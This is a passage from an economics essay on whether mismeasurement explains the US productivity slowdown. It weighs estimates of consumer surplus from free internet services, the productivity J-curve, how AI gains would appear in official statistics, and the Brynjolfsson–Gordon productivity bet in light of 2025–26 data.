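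Newer estimates cover more services and are much larger. Brynjolfsson values ten popular digital services, including Google Search, YouTube and Amazon, at $1.29 trillion for the United States, nearly half the missing output of 2015. *What is Generative AI Worth?* uses the same kind of experiment and puts the surplus from AI chatbots at $172 billion. Very preliminary results for 24 digital categories put the surplus at $900 a month per person, or about 18 percent of average income. Sums this large could matter for the slowdown, but they measure the total value of the services today, including what people already got from Google and Amazon in 2004.

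### Advertising and people's own time

Byrne and colleagues agree that free services are valuable to households, but they think little of this value belongs in GDP. Facebook and Google sell advertising, which the national accounts treat as an input that other businesses buy, as they have long done with advertising on broadcast television. One alternative is to treat the arrangement as barter, in which households watch advertisements in return for entertainment or information. The value of the free services in this trade cannot exceed what advertisers spend.

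Advertising of all kinds, including television and print, is about 1.3 percent of business output. (Gordon gives the same figure as a share of GDP.) Between 2004 and 2013, real advertising services grew 2 percent a year, while business output grew just over 1.5 percent. Counting the free services would therefore raise growth by less than

0.013 × (2.0 − 1.5) = 0.0065 percentage points a year.

The correction for the years before 2004 is at least as large as the one for later years, so the slowdown doesn't shrink. Gordon attributes this to Google and Facebook taking most of their advertising revenue from older media, especially newspapers and magazines. Byrne and colleagues also tried assuming that online advertising costs half as much as older advertising of the same quality, which adds about 0.025 points a year.

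The limit applies only to market value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that advertisers pay for the number of viewers, regardless of how much each viewer enjoys the content. Wikipedia carries no advertising, and GDP counts it at what it costs to run, about $0.2 billion in 2011.

Byrne and colleagues explain the rest of the value with Gary Becker's theory that households combine products they buy with their own time to make things they enjoy. A parent who plays soccer with a child needs a ball, which is in GDP, and an hour of free time, which is not. An evening on Facebook likewise requires a phone and an internet connection, which are in GDP, but it mainly takes up the user's time. Byrne and colleagues therefore call the benefit nonmarket production, which GDP has always left out.

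Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept much of this. They cite a proposal by Paul Schreyer of the OECD, under which households use free services, together with their own time and equipment, to produce leisure for themselves. The remaining disagreement is over whether productivity measures should include that leisure. They propose "Productivity-B", which is GDP-B divided by hours worked. This ratio counts the value of leisure but not the hours spent on it. If people spend an extra hour each evening on something they enjoy, Productivity-B rises even though nobody has produced more at work.

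Robert Hall warned in the 2016 discussion that consumer surplus cannot measure productivity, and that the surplus from a given output is a separate question. Gordon notes that games, videos and social networks on a phone do not generate business output that lets firms create jobs or raise wages. The government also cannot tax someone's enjoyment of Facebook to pay for Medicare. Free services therefore explain very little of the productivity slowdown. They could still mean that living standards grew faster than productivity, depending on the size of the surplus.

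### The largest estimate and Gordon's concession

Syverson collected the estimates available in 2016 and updated them to 2015. Four studies, mostly using data on purchases and prices, put household gains from broadband at between $17 billion and $132 billion a year. Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh valued the gains from free internet services at just over $100 billion. Each estimate is less than 5 percent of the missing output.

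Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow reached a much larger figure by counting the time people spent online as part of the price they paid. They estimated that internet access could be worth as much as 3 percent of people's "full income", meaning their money income plus the value of their leisure time. Syverson applied this percentage to 2015:

- Disposable income was $42,100 per person.
- Leisure came to 10.8 hours a day. At the average after-tax wage of $21.90 an hour, it was worth $86,300 a year.
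- Full income was therefore $128,400, and 3 percent of it is about $3,850.
- If 80 percent of Americans had broadband at home, the total surplus was $990 billion.

He then subtracted the surplus for 2004, when by his estimate broadband coverage was 12 percent. This left a gain of $842 billion, or 31 percent of the missing output.

Syverson chose generous assumptions. He valued all leisure at the average wage, even for people without jobs. His surplus per user is the same in both years, so the whole gain comes from the spread of broadband, as if dial-up had been worth nothing. His broadband share for 2004 also looks low. Gordon reports that 29 percent of households already had broadband that year, and using that figure would cut the gain to about $660 billion.

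In his comment on Byrne and colleagues, Gordon asked whether $842 billion was plausible. Divided among the 80 percent of people with broadband, it comes to about $3,300 each. He assumed that they spent one more hour a day online than before 2004, which makes each extra hour worth about $9. He would expect this to be well below the average after-tax wage of $22, as it is, because only half the population has a job and people do not value every leisure hour at their wage. Gordon counted only one of the roughly two hours a day that people spent online because some of that use dated from before 2004 and much of it apparently happened while they were also watching television, eating or waiting in line.

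This makes the estimate believable but doesn't confirm it. Gordon divided Syverson's total by an assumed number of hours, and two more hours would lower the value to $4.50 an hour. The Facebook experiment suggests an even lower value of roughly $2 an hour, since users spent about 240 hours a year on the site and valued it at $506.

Gordon nevertheless accepted the $842 billion, and he criticized his allies for being "too dismissive" of the surplus from free services. They had cited a later estimate by Brynjolfsson and Oh, in which the surplus grew by an average of $25.2 billion a year in 2002–11, equivalent to 0.3 points of annual growth in business output. Gordon doubled this to 0.6 points, on the grounds that $842 billion was almost a third of the $3 trillion in missing output. (The exact share is 28 percent, which gives 0.5 points.) With the correction of 0.3 points for IT prices, the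 slowdown is

1.8 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 1.5 percentage points a year.

The 0.3 points also include intangible investment, and other corrections reduce them to about 0.1 points, which would make the slowdown 1.3 points. Free services offset about 30 percent of the corrected slowdown in both cases. Gordon used the 0.6-point figure again in 2018 and added that most of the estimates in Syverson's survey would offset less than 0.1 points.

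### Comparing the surplus with earlier gains

Subtracting the full 0.6 points assumes that people gained no similar surplus in the decade before. David Romer raised this problem in the 2016 discussion, saying that new technologies affect the slowdown in living standards only if they add more surplus than earlier innovations did. He therefore thought that Byrne and colleagues had allowed too much for consumer surplus, whereas Gordon thought they had allowed too little.

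Gordon responds to the mismeasurement explanation by pointing to earlier benefits that GDP also left out. Running water ended the work of carrying pails from a well, and cars rid the streets of horse manure. Electric light, refrigerators and washing machines changed daily life at home. Free television reached almost every household between 1950 and 1955, and valuing the hours people spent watching it would produce an enormous gain for those years. In 1890, 22 percent of American infants died, and by 1950 only a small fraction did. Gordon argues that these benefits surely outweigh those of the free internet services that arrived in 2006–16. If so, counting everything would widen the gap in growth of output per person, which was 2.46 percent a year in 1920–70 and 0.35 percent in 2006–16.

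Some of the best support for this comes from Brynjolfsson, who is on the other side of the debate. In his preliminary survey, electricity and running water at home were among the things people valued most. The evidence on television is less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that free internet services brought a significantly larger annual gain than television, but the underlying study by Brynjolfsson and Oh covers 2002–11, so it can't show what television was worth when it first arrived.

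Gordon's comparison is convincing for the century before 1970, but it does not settle the comparison with 1995–2004. American homes had running water and refrigerators long before 1995, so these inventions added little to living standards in that decade. The relevant gains are from email, search engines, Wikipedia and early online shopping. Gordon lists these services in his 2016 comment but does not estimate their value. They must have been worth a lot, since search and email have by far the highest values in the 2017 surveys.

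Nobody ran choice experiments in 1995 or 2004. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that they cannot make up for GDP's past omissions, such as radio and television. Brynjolfsson has since worked on a substitute in which a language model answers as a Facebook user from an earlier year would. Its median answers for 2016–24 were close to those of real users, but there are no surveys from 1995–2004 to check it against.

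Syverson's figures allow a rough comparison of 1995–2004 with 2004–2013. Goolsbee and Klenow used data from 2005, when many people still had dial-up, so it is reasonable to apply the $3,850 to everyone with internet access. The share of households online rose by 51 percentage points in the first period and 19 points in the second. If the internet was worth the same to each user throughout, it added about $1,960 per American in the first period and $730 in the second. Growth in living standards would then have slowed even more than productivity growth.

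However, the internet may well have become more valuable to each user. Facebook, YouTube and Google Maps all appeared after the slowdown began, and Brynjolfsson and Oh found larger annual gains after 2005. If the value per user rose by more than about 43 percent between 2004 and 2013, the later gain exceeded the earlier one, and free services softened the slowdown in living standards. But to make up for all of the missing output, the value would have had to more than quadruple, from $3,850 to about $16,700 per user per year.

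## Whether gains from AI would appear in the statistics

In his 2018 paper, written more than four years before ChatGPT was released, Gordon forecast that the effects of artificial intelligence would be "evolutionary" rather than revolutionary. He still held this view in March 2025, when he told a reporter for Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, "It's not going to be a revolution." He expected AI to raise productivity, but by much less than electricity or computers had. He pointed out that smartphones and apps had brought only modest growth, and he doubted that AI could take over enough tasks at work to make much difference to the whole economy.

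His doubt about tasks already looks outdated. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) note that AI models can complete longer and longer software development tasks. They also cite the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. But a proof adds nothing to business output by itself, so Gordon could still be right about productivity.

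In the interview, Gordon discussed how large the gains from AI would be but did not apply his work on measurement to them. That work implies that if AI raises what businesses produce per hour, the official figures should rise, as they did in 1995–2004. Anyone who blames weak figures on measurement would have to show that AI makes the errors larger than before.

### Which gains GDP would record

The simplest case is a business that does the same work in less time. In Brynjolfsson's research, a language model made customer service agents up to 34 percent more productive. If a call center handles the same calls with fewer hours of work, labor productivity rises, and nobody has to estimate the AI's quality.

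Productivity is harder to measure in services that firms bill by the hour. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract review that takes two hours. With AI, the review takes one hour and the firm charges $500. If statisticians track the price of a review, they find that it has halved, so they record the same output in half the hours and measured productivity doubles. If they track the hourly rate, they find no change in price, so they record half the output in half the hours and measured productivity stays the same.

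Gordon's argument is weaker when applied to AI. He could reply to Feldstein that errors in measuring services were not new, but AI is especially useful for office work, so it could make those errors grow. If services whose productivity gains go unmeasured made up 10 percent of business output, and AI raised their productivity by 3 percent a year, the statistics would miss 0.3 percentage points of annual growth.

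Errors in measuring the price of AI matter less when the buyer is another business. Suppose a company pays the same for its AI subscription as last year but gets a much better model. Statisticians who miss the improvement understate the AI developer's output and the customer's inputs by the same amount, so the errors cancel out in GDP. If the better model helps the customer produce more, that gain appears in the customer's output.

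When households buy AI, the errors don't cancel. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. If statisticians ignore those features, they count some of the improvement as inflation. So far the effect on total growth is probably small. If households spent 0.1 percent of GDP on AI, and the price index missed improvements worth 50 percent a year, measured growth would be 0.05 percentage points too low.

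Free chatbots mostly produce consumer surplus, which GDP leaves out. *What is Generative AI Worth?* estimates this surplus at $172 billion, about 0.6 percent of a GDP of roughly $30 trillion. Few people used such chatbots before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so counting the whole amount would have added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth since then. The net benefit is smaller, because people now ask chatbots things they used to look up with a free search engine. GDP could even fall if people replace paid tutoring or translation with a free chatbot.

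If statisticians miss an improvement in foreign-made chips and servers, GDP doesn't change but TFP growth looks too high, as with earlier imported computers. Labor productivity is the safer measure here because it counts output without dividing it between machines and innovation.

### The productivity J-curve

Gains from AI could also arrive late. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) considered four possible reasons why productivity grew slowly while AI advanced: false hopes, mismeasurement, gains that went to a few at the expense of others, and delays in putting the technology to use. They thought delays mattered most, because businesses have to reorganize their work before a technology like AI raises their productivity.

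The three economists later described how this reorganization distorts the statistics, in a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year, or $10 million in total. One year, ten of them stop making goods to redesign the company's work around AI and train their colleagues. The company now produces $9 million worth of goods, and measured output per worker falls 10 percent. But the redesign and training have lasting value. If they are worth the $1 million of goods the ten employees would otherwise have made, true output is still $10 million.

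The next year all 100 employees are back at their usual work, and the new methods help them produce $10.3 million worth of goods. Measured output rises from $9 million to $10.3 million, so measured productivity rises 14 percent, while true productivity rises 3 percent. TFP also looks too high compared with the years before the change. The extra $300,000 is the return on a $1 million investment, but statisticians never counted the investment, so they attribute the gain to innovation.

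In the whole economy, some companies are investing while others are already benefiting. The amount of TFP growth that the statistics miss is roughly

*s<sub>I</sub>g<sub>I</sub>* − *s<sub>K</sub>g<sub>K</sub>*,

where *s<sub>I</sub>* is uncounted investment as a share of output and *s<sub>K</sub>* is the share of income earned by the uncounted assets. The two growth rates, *g<sub>I</sub>* and *g<sub>K</sub>*, show how much faster the uncounted investment and assets grow than measured output and inputs. Suppose that early in a boom, the investment is 2 percent of output and grows 20 points faster than the rest, while the assets earn 1 percent of income and grow 10 points faster. The statistics then miss 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 points of growth a year. Later the investment grows no faster than the rest, but the assets earn 4 percent of income and still grow 5 points faster. Measured TFP growth is now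 0.2 points too high.

Syverson can support the J-curve theory and still reject the mismeasurement explanation for the slowdown after 2004. The J-curve concerns investment by businesses, which should eventually increase their recorded sales, whereas the value of a free service to its users may never appear in business output. The theory is also compatible with a real slowdown, since it implies that most of the gains from AI had not yet arrived. In 2016, Syverson tested the claim that the economy was already producing trillions of dollars of uncounted output.

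The J-curve doesn't support the mismeasurement explanation either. When Byrne and colleagues counted training and reorganization for the years up to 2014, the slowdown in labor productivity became larger.

The theory's weakness is that it doesn't specify how long the investment phase lasts, so its supporters can attribute weak productivity growth to investment for any number of years. Brynjolfsson says electricity took about 30 years to have its full effect, but he expects AI to be much faster because it needs no specialized hardware or skills.

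### The bet

Brynjolfsson and Gordon have a $400 bet on Long Bets, a website for public predictions. Brynjolfsson predicts that productivity in private nonfarm business will grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, and Gordon predicts that it won't. Gordon noted that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a 2026 post by one of Brynjolfsson's business partners.

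The bet depends on official figures, so neither man can appeal to consumer surplus or uncounted investment, but revisions to the figures count. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked between the spring of 2024 and the fall of 2025 and left its output estimates unchanged. The revision and a new quarter of data raised average productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

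The next table gives official growth rates for labor productivity in nonfarm business. All but the last row come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in September, and the last comes from the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

| Period | Growth, percent a year |
| --- | --- |
| Since the start of 1947 | 2.1 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
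| End of 2019 to second quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the latest quarter reported, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) puts the estimate for the second quarter at 2.1 percent, up from 1.4 percent in September.

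These figures put Brynjolfsson well ahead. If productivity at the end of 2019 is set at 100, growth of 2.1 percent a year brings it to 114.5 in the second quarter of 2026. The revision and the new quarter raise it to about 115.7, which makes the average so far about 2.2 percent a year. The bet starts one quarter later. If productivity was the same in that quarter, Brynjolfsson needs it to reach

100 × 1.018^9.75 = 119.0

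by the end of 2029. Over the remaining three and a quarter years, this requires growth of only

(119.0 / 115.7)^(1/3.25) − 1 = 0.9 percent a year.

Gordon therefore needs productivity to grow more slowly than it did in the 2010s. If growth returned to that decade's 1.1 percent, the final average would be just under 1.9 percent, and Brynjolfsson would narrowly win. The starting point could change that result, because Brynjolfsson needs 1.2 percent a year if productivity was 1 percent higher in the first quarter of 2020 than at the end of 2019. A deep recession or a large revision could also decide the bet for Gordon. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters answering *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson's side a 66 percent chance.

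A win for Brynjolfsson would not prove that AI caused the growth, because the bet covers productivity growth from any source.

### Did growth rise, and did AI cause it?

Productivity growth has averaged 2.1 percent since 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Syverson reported 2.84 percent for 1995–2004 and 1.32 percent for 2005–15, so growth has recovered about half of what it lost after 2004.

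It is less clear that growth took off in 2025. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the gains from AI were finally visible. He estimated productivity growth at 2.7 percent for 2025, nearly double the ten-year average, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He based the estimate on GDP growth of 3.7 percent and a downward revision to employment growth. He concluded that the US was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase".

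The official figure for productivity growth in 2025 is now 2.1 percent, or 2.5 percent from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. Both are good by recent standards, but productivity grew 3.0 percent in 2024. Single quarters are even less informative, since annualized growth ranged from −0.9 to 5.2 percent within 2025.

Brynjolfsson co-founded a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, but other economists also see an effect. Imas reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that Jason Furman of Harvard, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, now agrees with Brynjolfsson that AI is raising the national figures. Imas had thought that the gains found in studies of individual workers did not yet show up in national data, but he changed his mind after the same upward revision.

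Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, disagreed. "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2026), adapting Robert Solow's 1987 line about computers. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026) made the same comparison three months later.

Large gains for individual workers can easily disappear in the national figures. Suppose 20 percent of workers use AI for a third of their work, and it makes them 15 percent more productive at that part. Total productivity rises by

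0.20 × 0.33 × 0.15 = 1 percent.

Spread over three years, that is about 0.3 points a year, which would be hard to detect in such volatile data. The gain would be smaller if workers spent some of the saved time on breaks.

Carollo and colleagues also find that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. They still expect large and lasting effects. Daniel Rock, one of the economists who proposed the J-curve, accepts that generative AI is too new to have had much effect, but thinks today's figures reflect the machine learning systems of the 2010s. His explanation would fit the timing, but it needs evidence that the industries that adopted those systems are the ones where productivity improved.

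Philip Luck looked for an industry pattern of this kind in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He used six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on labor after 2022 or where productivity growth had picked up by 2024.

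Luck's own explanation is that companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, while they waited for demand to recover, and later let the surplus shrink. Industries that had kept the most surplus labor did cut back the most after 2022. Output grew at about the same pace as in 2013–19, but labor grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly. In the late-1990s boom, by contrast, output growth sped up to about 5 percent a year.

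Surplus labor is a good explanation for part of the growth after 2022, but not for the higher average since 2019. Output per hour falls while companies keep spare workers and recovers when those workers leave. The 2.1 percent average covers both stages, so the effects should roughly cancel, and something else probably accounts for most of the improvement on the previous cycle.

Luck's evidence on TFP is a bigger problem for Brynjolfsson. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimates TFP growth after removing the effect of using workers and equipment more intensively. By this measure, TFP grew only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew about 2.5 percent. In a harvest phase, measured TFP should be growing unusually fast because it includes the returns on uncounted investment. One year of a volatile series can't rule out a harvest phase, but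 there is no sign in it that one has begun.

Luck's industry data end in 2024, so they can't show what AI has done since. His explanation also implies that growth will fade once companies have no surplus workers left to shed. In February 2026, however, the Congressional Budget Office added an AI productivity gain to its budget forecast for the first time. Luck calculates that if the recent gains turn out to be temporary, the government could have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years.
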